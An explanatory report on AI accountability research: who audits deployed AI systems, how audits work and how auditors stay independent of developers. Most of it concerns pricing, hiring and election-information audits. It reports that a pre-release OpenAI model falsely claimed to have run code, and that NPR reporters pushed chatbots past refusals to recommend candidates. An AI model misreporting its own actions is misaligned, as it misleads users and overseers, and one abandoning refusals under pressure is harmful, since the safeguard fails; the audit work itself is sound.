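# AI accountability research: who does it, how outsiders audit AI systems, and how they stay independent of developers

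## What AI accountability research is and where it came from

AI accountability research is the study of AI systems already in use, aimed at making the companies and public bodies behind them answer for the systems' effects. The researchers publish what they find and usually work without help from the system's developer. Their main tool is the audit, a structured test of a system against a stated standard or question, with a reported result.

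One example of AI accountability research is a test of grocery prices. In September 2025, volunteers in four US cities opened Instacart, a grocery delivery app, and added the same products from the same store to their carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Gardner and Gedye (2026) report 437 volunteers and five controlled experiments in *Same Cart Different Price*, their slides for a United Nations working group. Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price, according to *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79, and Quartz reported that totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

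The testers never saw inside the pricing software, which came from Eversight, an AI firm that Instacart had bought in 2022. They compared prices for the same products at the same store at the same time, so they could show that different people were getting different prices, but not how the software decided who saw which price. Thirteen days after the report came out, Instacart announced that it was ending the program. Fortune (2025) reported that the program had been meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay.

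### Audits, auditors and access

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its stated or implied purpose. Training a toy model to study fairness in the abstract is not an audit under this definition, because it has no identified target. The expectations can be as loose as a set of published principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, which flags a selection procedure when one group's pass rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. The expectation applied to Instacart was Consumer Reports' statement that "the price should be the price for everyone" (2025).

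Auditors differ mainly in their contracts with the developer. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls an audit first-party if a developer examines its own product and second-party if the developer hires someone else to do so, such as a consulting firm like Deloitte or PwC. It calls an auditor third-party if they have no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older convention from other industries, in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the job, and investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally audits. Birhane and colleagues do not number the categories and call any auditor with a contract "internal". AI Now's usage is better for judging independence, because the contract matters more than the job title.

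In December 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These auditors will be external because they work for another firm, but they will be under contract to the companies they examine, which makes them second-party auditors. The accord that set the deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

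How much an auditor can learn also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, either by typing or through an API, a programming interface that lets a script query the system. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), and train the model further. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add grey-box access, which gives a partial view, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. They conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024)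 argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum can still be too little for a thorough audit. The Instacart shoppers arguably had less than this minimum, because each of them could see only what the app displayed to one account.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Auditing is a much older method than the AI systems it is now used to study. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. Civil rights had no statutory protection yet, so the groups relied on persuasion, and some met with the organisations they had tested to go through the results. By the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring tests for housing discrimination across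 the country, and the results influenced federal policy.

In a paired test, two testers, one Black and one white, ask the same agent about the same home. The researcher matches them on age, appearance and whatever else can be controlled. One pair proves little, since the agent may have been busy or in a bad mood. Over hundreds of pairs such accidents should even out, and if white testers still hear about more homes, race is the likely explanation. It isn't certain, because two people always differ in ways nobody thought to match, and a tester who expects discrimination may behave in a way that provokes it.

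Researchers later replaced live testers with written applications. In a correspondence test, they write equivalent résumés, assign each a name such as Emily or Lakisha at random, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, the gap in callback rates estimates the effect of the name itself. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, and the white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. But callbacks are only one stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Substantial further discrimination took place after the callback, a stage most of the studies did not cover.

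All of these tests deceive people and waste their time without their consent. Social scientists accept this because they judge the risk small and the benefit large, and courts have held the classic studies legal, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023). But when a Columbia business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants in 2001 falsely claiming food poisoning, two dozen owners sued.

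*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to software. Its opening case is SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines built and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to get this preferential display, and in 1984 regulators ordered the operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. By 2014, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had also found that Google ads hinting at an arrest were 25% more likely to appear for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. Penn HCI, a University of Pennsylvania research group, places this result among the milestones of auditing.

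Sandvig and colleagues outlined five designs for algorithm audits, from reading a platform's code to enlisting volunteers. They expected these audits to meet more opposition than the housing studies of the 1970s, which estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord had much reason to fight the result. A few companies dominate each online market (Google's share of search was as high as 98% in some countries), so an algorithm audit nearly always ends in a finding about one named firm. Sandvig and colleagues therefore wrote that these audits have an "inherently oppositional character", and they expected organised corporate resistance, especially from companies that had done wrong.

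Software is easier to test repeatedly than people are. An employer who receives the same résumé forty times will notice, but an auditor can query an AI system over and over, as Cen and Alur point out. They add that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That seems too strong, because it holds only if the auditor is querying the same version, under the same settings, as everyone else.

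A series of workshops on fairness and accountability in machine learning soon grew into the field's own conference, FAT*, which was renamed ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting. It first met in New York in February 2018, with more than 450 expected attendees and 17 peer-reviewed papers, according to ACM FAccT. One of the papers was Gender Shades, a test of commercial face-analysis products. In 2026 the conference received 985 submissions and accepted 325, of which 115 gave evaluation as their main subject, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). Vecchione and colleagues complain that the word "audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including many with no experiment and no connection to discrimination.

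### What turns a measurement into accountability

Proving that a system treats people unequally does not oblige anyone to act. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body having to examine it.

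The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose waste and suggest remedies but usually leave enforcement to parliament. A third-party AI auditor is in a similar position, except that an ombudsman normally has a legal right to demand answers.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same definition to AI and states the last condition bluntly: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens is a little more permissive, requiring only that consequences be possible. The difference matters for audits because a company may repair a product out of fear of a regulator who never acts. That counts as accountability under Bovens's definition, and probably should. Kun also worries more broadly that the threat is often missing. Makers of network equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody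 would buy a wifi hotspot that works with only some devices, but neither customers nor the law yet put that kind of pressure reliably on AI products.

Instacart didn't have to explain itself to the 437 testers, and they had no power to penalise it. So the organisers asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general to investigate. The company backed down amid customer anger, and Consumer Reports credited the testers' investigation. The screenshots mattered because shoppers could leave and regulators might act. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from NTIA, a US government agency, describes the general pattern as a chain in which information feeds independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds consequences such as liability and regulation.

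Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audits lead to the accountability the auditors wanted, and a weak audit can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a 2026 study of audits of DNA-analysis software, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It also cites research suggesting that an audit can meet the requirements of New York City's law on hiring tools and still assess bias incompletely. The AI Now Institute objects to the whole approach, arguing that audits put the burden of proof on those with the fewest resources and draw attention away from whether a system should exist. This is a serious objection to making audits the centre of AI policy, but a weaker one to using them as a source of evidence, which people who want to ban a system also need.

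### How it differs from a developer's own testing

Developers also test their own systems, often with the same measurements. Verma, Padh and Thelisson write in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that internal audits serve quality assurance, legal compliance and the control of reputational risk. Companies seldom share the results, which is partly why outsiders find them less credible. Most of this testing happens before release. The audit researcher Deborah Raji argues in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that it tends to serve the customer. For a policing tool, the customer is the police department, and the person the tool wrongly identifies has no say in what gets tested.

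Testing a product as people use it can give different results from testing it as its maker intends. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product at its default confidence threshold of 80%, and the product wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used 99%, the threshold the company recommended for public safety work. Vecchione and colleagues think audits are most meaningful under actual conditions of use, and cite research showing that police departments routinely depart from good practice with these tools.

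Birhane and colleagues count even an in-house assessment as an audit if the team doing it is separate enough from the engineers who built the system. But if the company keeps the result private, outsiders can't use it to hold the company to account.

### Four ways to depend on a developer

An auditor can depend on a developer even without a contract, because the developer can give or withhold money, access, permission to publish, and jobs. Independence is a matter of degree in each of these areas, and an auditor may have much more of it in one than in another.

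Money is the most familiar way for researchers to become dependent on developers. Google and Facebook Research helped fund the first FAT* conference, alongside the MacArthur Foundation and others. The program included a paper on discrimination in targeted advertising, the source of most of both companies' revenue. A conference grant probably gives a company less leverage than a fee for a particular audit, and a fee probably gives it less than a salary does.

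Access varies just as widely. Anyone can open a customer account, though the company can close it. An auditor who needs the weights of a closed model depends entirely on the developer. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of leading closed models had relied on access that developers granted voluntarily, most of it black-box. Some companies want access to stay limited. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output testing.

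A contract can restrict an auditor's right to publish even when the audit is sound. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its product. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting that followed as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls the publication process. A less restrictive contract might let the developer check a draft only for trade secrets.

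Employees are the researchers most constrained by their ties to a developer. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team who were working on critiques of large language models, and blocked publication of their work. The technology later became central to the company's plans. Doctoral students who hope to work at such a company feel a weaker form of the same pressure.

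The Instacart testers were fairly independent on all four counts, which is also why they knew so little about the software. Birhane and colleagues describe the same problem for external auditors in general, who typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation and can face corporate retaliation after they publish.

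## The people and institutions that do it

Nobody needs a licence to call themselves an AI auditor, which makes auditors hard to count. In the best-known attempt, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit AI systems or do closely related work. They also interviewed ten leading figures and surveyed contacts at every organisation on the list, receiving 152 replies.

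Only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever taken part in an audit. Twelve said they had worked as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party (people could choose more than one answer, and some evidently chose none). The survey went out only in English and included just one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America. It gives a decent picture of professional auditors in the US and Europe but a limited one of third-party auditors, who matter most for independence, because in a group of eleven one person's answer moves the result by nine percentage points.

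### What auditors do, and what stops them

About 77% of the auditors checked a system's accuracy and statistical fairness, and the same share checked the quality of its training data. Only about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision, and 24% looked at protection for whistleblowers. Most had built their own methods, and 7% used a standard framework and set of tools.

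Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven gave documentation and four gave results, although 82% of respondents favoured disclosure in principle. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, told the interviewers that she can't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". Yet when respondents named the best auditors, they chose people who had published at least one audit, and O'Neil got the most mentions.

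The auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their biggest barriers. Some interviewees traced the unwillingness to company lawyers, who think a firm is safer if it doesn't know that its model discriminates. Even when an audit went ahead, 65% of auditors had no commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made.

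This ranking probably fits contractors better than outsiders. An auditor who depends on a company for data and a fee also needs its consent, but the Instacart shoppers never asked for it. The one third-party auditor among the interviewees, an anonymous journalist, named the law as the biggest barrier, because automated data collection often breaks a website's terms of service. No first-party auditor lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. In this small sample, auditors with a contract didn't have much better access than those without one, and they often lost the right to publish.

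Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits. Auditors would gain business from such a law, so their support is weak evidence for it, though most respondents were not auditors. Accrediting auditors was far less popular, and 75 people ranked it last among 13 possible reforms. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering accreditation, but acknowledge that it could shut out journalists and community groups.

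For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms or pressing for change afterwards. Government agencies employed the largest group of interviewees, and only two worked for news organisations. They recruited interviewees partly through their own professional contacts. The five researchers behind this study also wrote the survey of AI audits by Birhane and colleagues, and one of them, Raji, helped write the field scan. Much of what is known about the field therefore comes from a few of its own members, who know it well but may overlook some of the people in it.

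### University groups

Universities employ many third-party auditors and seldom approve their papers before publication, but they can refuse ethical approval or let a fixed-term contract run out. One university group is the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, founded in 2024 by Abeba Birhane, who moved into auditing partway through a doctorate in cognitive science. The lab belongs to the School of Computer Science and Statistics and to ADAPT, a publicly funded Irish research centre. Trinity says the lab started with a grant from three philanthropic groups. The university's academic staff have some legal protection from their employer, because under Ireland's Universities Act 1997 they must not suffer for stating controversial or unpopular opinions.

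The AI Accountability Lab's *People* page lists a core team of nine in 2026, including Maribeth Rauh, a former research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Harshvardhan Pandit, who works on privacy standards and is a nominated technical expert for the European Data Protection Board. Former employees of a developer bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they may also have old loyalties or grievances, and a reader can't easily tell which.

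One of the lab's audits, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), covered apps that simulate a friend or romantic partner. The team started from a list of more than 130 apps and chose five with the largest user bases, including Replika and Nomi. They needed nothing from the companies. One researcher created ordinary accounts on factory-reset phones and followed a script in three rounds: signing up, using the free features, then paying for a subscription and cancelling it. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. For the second and third rounds, two people separately marked up the recordings of each app and then compared notes.

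They looked mainly for dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users to benefit the designer at the user's expense, and found them in every app. The annotators recorded 87 instances in one category, misleading or hidden information, and disagreed about four. Another team might get a different total, because deciding what counts as manipulative takes judgement, but Rauh and colleagues published their annotation questions, so anyone with a phone and a subscription could repeat the study. In a separate policy brief, the lab told regulators that several apps' terms apply foreign law without regard for the rights of UK and EU users.

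The lab studies the politics of AI as well as its products. In May 2026 it published a study of corporate capture, in which regulators come to serve companies rather than the public. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) reports that the team identified 27 patterns of capture and then found 249 cases in 100 news articles about four events, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The count measures how often the press described such behaviour, not how much the behaviour changed the rules.

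The AI Accountability Lab is much more independent of developers than it is neutral about their products, and it doesn't claim to be neutral. One of its stated aims is to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies". In October 2026, its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* called refusing to use generative AI on ethical grounds a valid position for a researcher.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which the engineering and public affairs schools run together, became known for measuring how a million websites track their visitors, and its researchers have since begun testing AI agents. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models started the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score in the first edition, in 2023, was 37 out of 100. A company could score well with a harmful product,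 because the index doesn't measure harm. At Berkeley, Ziad Obermeyer led a 2019 study of software that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the software underestimated their needs.

Academics who audit AI systems aren't always third-party auditors. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, both academics, audited the hiring software company pymetrics as its contractors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe an open letter in which members of the FAccT community objected to pymetrics marketing the result as a "third-party audit", since the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that many prominent ones were collaborations with large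 technology companies, usually about the companies' own systems. Academic auditors also tend to stop once they have published. Among audits of particular products, models or algorithms, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability".

### Foundations and their fellowships

Foundations fund some researchers' time, whether or not a university also employs them. Birhane and Raji, for instance, have both listed the Mozilla Foundation alongside a university on their papers. The foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered up to ten fellowships, with auditing AI systems as one of six focus areas. Independent fellows choose their own project, while embedded fellows work on a problem that a host organisation has picked, such as surveillance in the Middle East and North Africa. Fellows own what they produce but must release code and non-confidential content under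 open licences, whereas a consultant's confidentiality agreement restricts what they can share.

Fellowships are limited by their short duration. Mozilla expects projects to take 12 months, and a foundation's priorities can change faster than a research programme can. In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30% of its staff and, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff*, eliminated its advocacy and global programs divisions. A spokesperson told Silicon Republic that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the foundation's work.

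The Ada Lovelace Institute in London is a more permanent arrangement. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 with partners that included the Royal Society and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The institute says in its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) that it operates independently of government and the technology industry. It isn't independent of Nuffield, because its board is not a separate legal entity and answers to Nuffield's trustees, according to the institute's *Oversight Board* page. The board oversees strategy and the work plan, and can contribute to a research project if the institute's executives ask.

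Past appointees to that board include a research director at Google DeepMind and the head of responsible AI at Accenture, a consulting firm, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures. Board members must declare conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that either appointee influenced a finding. But a board that sets priorities can influence which questions the institute studies, even without changing its findings. The institute mostly publishes policy research rather than tests of named products. Its May 2026 report *Measuring Up*, for example, warned that the UK government lacks ways to tell whether its AI oversight works (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

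### Free-standing nonprofits

A nonprofit with its own board doesn't answer to a university or parent foundation, but it still has to keep its donors. The AI Now Institute began at New York University and became independent in mid-2022. It takes no money from corporate donors, and much of its work is political. Its staff testified to both houses of the US Congress in June 2026, and in October it hosted New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, at an event with More Perfect Union, one of the groups behind the Instacart test.

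Data & Society, also in New York, studies the social effects of AI and automation, often through interviews and fieldwork. The Algorithmic Justice League, which published the field scan, grew out of Joy Buolamwini's research on face analysis. It combines research with campaigning and art.

In Europe, AlgorithmWatch in Berlin and AI Forensics in Paris do more direct testing. In 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. Riccardo Angius, now a doctoral researcher at the Trinity lab, worked with both groups. Some nonprofits go to court instead. Birhane and colleagues credit the legal nonprofit Foxglove with stopping the UK Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

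### Timnit Gebru, Google and DAIR

The best-known departure from a company is Timnit Gebru's. Gebru, who wrote the Gender Shades study with Buolamwini, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when she and several colleagues submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to FAccT. The paper warned that large language models did considerable harm to the environment, absorbed prejudice from training data too large for anyone to inspect, and produced fluent text that people would mistake for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

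Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and how the decision had been made, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions she would work out a leaving date. She also sent an internal mailing list a message attacking the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and cited that message as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and Google fired her.

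Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers disputed that such a review was normal procedure. One of them, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

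On either account, Google's managers had tried to keep their own researchers' names off the paper. They could not stop its publication in March 2021, because two of its authors worked at the University of Washington. By then Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with foundation money. No developer has the authority to block its papers. Its early work included using satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid in South African neighbourhoods. It later helped data workers, the people who label and filter training data, document their own working conditions. A university might have struggled to house this project because the workers act as researchers.

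### Newsrooms

Editors and lawyers decide what a newspaper or news site publishes. This is a stricter check than most academics face, but the developer has no part in it. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, published one of the field's founding audits in 2016. Its reporters analysed a score that courts used to predict reoffending, and found that Black defendants were wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants were. The Markup, which specialises in investigating technology, joined the Californian news organisation CalMatters in 2024. Lighthouse Reports, based in the Netherlands, works with larger outlets. In 2023 it published an investigation of an algorithm that Rotterdam had used to pick welfare recipients for fraud checks. Lighthouse had obtained the model itself, which few outside auditors manage to do.

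Some journalists also use an unusual form of peer review, in which the target of an audit checks the work harder than academic referees usually do. The anonymous journalist in the field scan described sending the target the full method, data and code before publication, because no one has a stronger incentive to find a mistake.

### Nonprofits that test frontier models

A newer group of nonprofits studies the most capable general-purpose models, sometimes before their public release. METR, in Berkeley, began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transluce, which Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched in 2024, builds open tools for examining how models behave. In 2025 it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's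 o3 and found that the model often generated false claims of having run code on a computer it didn't have.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of frontier models should be done rather than selling or performing them as a business. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he said that he wanted to publish more freely and that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation from inside it. Gebru's split from Google was far more bitter, but she also concluded that she could do her work better elsewhere.

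Each of these groups reaches its own conclusions, but the developer decides whether they can see an unreleased model. Some evaluators now work inside developers' organisations under agreed terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard for these arrangements.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Most of the older organisations study harm that AI already does to identifiable people, such as a wrongful arrest or a refused loan. METR and groups like it worry mainly about what more capable systems could do, including causing human extinction. The two camps have often been hostile to each other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and her co-authors on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper replied that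 the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Researchers who study present harms have reason to be suspicious of those who focus on future catastrophes. A company that warns about the power of its future products is also advertising them, and a regulator occupied with a hypothetical superintelligence may neglect a hiring tool that is rejecting people today. They also think their own claims are easier to test, because anyone can check whether two shoppers are charged different prices, while a forecast of catastrophe can't be checked that way until it is too late to act on it.

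The other camp thinks that last point makes the work urgent. An audit of a deployed system finds harm after it has started, which is tolerable if the company can then fix the product or compensate people. Nobody could do either after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, so this camp argues that even a fairly small probability of one justifies testing models before release. Many add that they want work on discrimination and privacy to continue, and that some measures, such as outside testing and disclosure, would help with both kinds of harm.

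Part of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, and audits of current products won't settle that. The claim that one concern crowds out the other is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but the crowding-out argument could still be right about legislators and donors, who have fixed amounts of time and money.

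The Ada Lovelace Institute takes neither side, and its strategy predicts that each of these accounts will prove incomplete on its own.

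## How outsiders collect evidence on a deployed system

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit an online platform from outside. An auditor can read the platform's code, ask users what they see, download public pages in bulk (scraping), run fake accounts controlled by software (sock puppets), or recruit people to carry out set tasks, as the organisers of the Instacart test did.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that auditing a system by reading its code would work. Companies treat code as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers. Reddit published much of its ranking code but withheld a part that protects its votes from bots. Even with the published part, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did. Bad behaviour may also appear only when the code runs on particular data, so an auditor who has the code still needs to run it on data and examine the output.

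Surveys are easier to arrange, but people misremember what they did online or give the answer they think they should. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which the pressure to give an acceptable answer produced error rates as high as 50%. They preferred recruited testers, partly because US computer-crime law seemed to threaten researchers who let a program act as a user. The law probably didn't threaten researchers who paid a person to do the same thing, a distinction Sandvig and colleagues admitted seemed absurd.

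The Ada Lovelace Institute's (2021) review of audit methods for regulators added a sixth design, in which auditors query a system through its API. Auditors can also gather evidence without using the running system, by obtaining internal records or examining a model's training data.

### Asking a chatbot questions

To test a chatbot, an auditor needs an account, a list of questions and a list of correct answers. A script sends each question through the API, ideally several times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. The script saves each reply with the date and model version. People then mark the replies against the correct answers. The auditor can also type the questions into the public app, which is slower but closer to what users do.

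Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran a test like this for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. It put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to a summary of the NPR story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

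Accuracy varied far more between products than between questions. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is reasonable because a chatbot app consists of a model and whatever the company adds to it, such as standing instructions, web search and filters, and an API query may reach the model without some of these. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve Claude's responses to people who want voting advice. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*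 (2026) describes a similar addition to ChatGPT, which displays voting information from a nonprofit partner, Democracy Works, when people in the US ask about voting. A script that queries only the underlying model could miss this information.

The testers answered that they had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. If so, missing safeguards don't explain why Claude did so badly. But the comparison was internal, and how much it proves depends on how many questions it covered and whether they included the kind Claude got wrong.

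*Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), from AI Democracy Projects, describes a test in which about 50 election officials, researchers and journalists put common voter questions to five models through developer interfaces (APIs) and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that APIs don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Meta dismissed the results for that reason, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, avoided this problem by testing products that voters use, ChatGPT's free tier and Google's search AI, as CyberScoop reported. Testers could also ask most of the questions through the API, repeat a random selection in the app, and publish both sets of answers, which would take less work than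 asking every question in the app.

The rules for marking answers matter as much as the interface. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six chatbots before the same elections and found fault with 29% of their answers to general questions in English. That is about twice the rate in the Dewey Square test, but more than half of the faulty answers were only incomplete or unclear. About 12% of all the answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to Dewey Square's 13.9%. The two teams disagreed more about how serious the errors were. ISD judged that all of these errors could meaningfully mislead a voter, while Dewey Square judged that fewer than half of its errors could.

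A stricter scoring rule can make the same kind of product look much worse. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". People can disagree much more about whether a source is good than about the date of an election, so the 36% figure is more useful.

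### Accounts that pose as users

A sock puppet audit applies the old résumé test to a system that adapts to each user, where one neutral question can't show what different people get. The auditor creates several accounts that differ in one respect, then has software operate them all in the same way and record what the system shows each one. As with the résumés, a consistent gap is good evidence that this one difference caused it. According to a *List of algorithm audits*, Mikians and colleagues used sock puppets to look for online price discrimination in 2012 and switched to real people a year later.

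The Wall Street Journal ran one of the best-known sock puppet audits in 2021. It set up dozens of automated accounts on TikTok and assigned each one interests, which the account expressed only by lingering on some videos and skipping others. One account lingered on videos about sadness. After about 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that real people have more varied interests than a bot. That is true, so the 93% is not an estimate of what a typical sad teenager sees. But the experiment showed that watching time alone was enough to produce that feed.

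Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that fake accounts feed false data into the system under study. A few dozen accounts are unlikely to disturb a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but an audit might change how a small service behaves. Fake accounts also usually break a platform's terms of service. Their one large advantage over volunteers is that they let an auditor study sensitive subjects such as HIV or poverty without asking anyone to reveal their own circumstances.

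Auditors can pose as different kinds of chatbot users without creating fake accounts. NPR's reporters played three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters got around most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. None gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

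According to Anthropic, people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a sample from one week in September 2026. Outsiders can't calculate this figure because only the developer can see everyone's conversations. The figure bears on how much harm the weakness is likely to do, though even 0.01% may be a lot of voters if there are enough conversations. It doesn't refute NPR, which tested whether the refusals hold when someone pushes.

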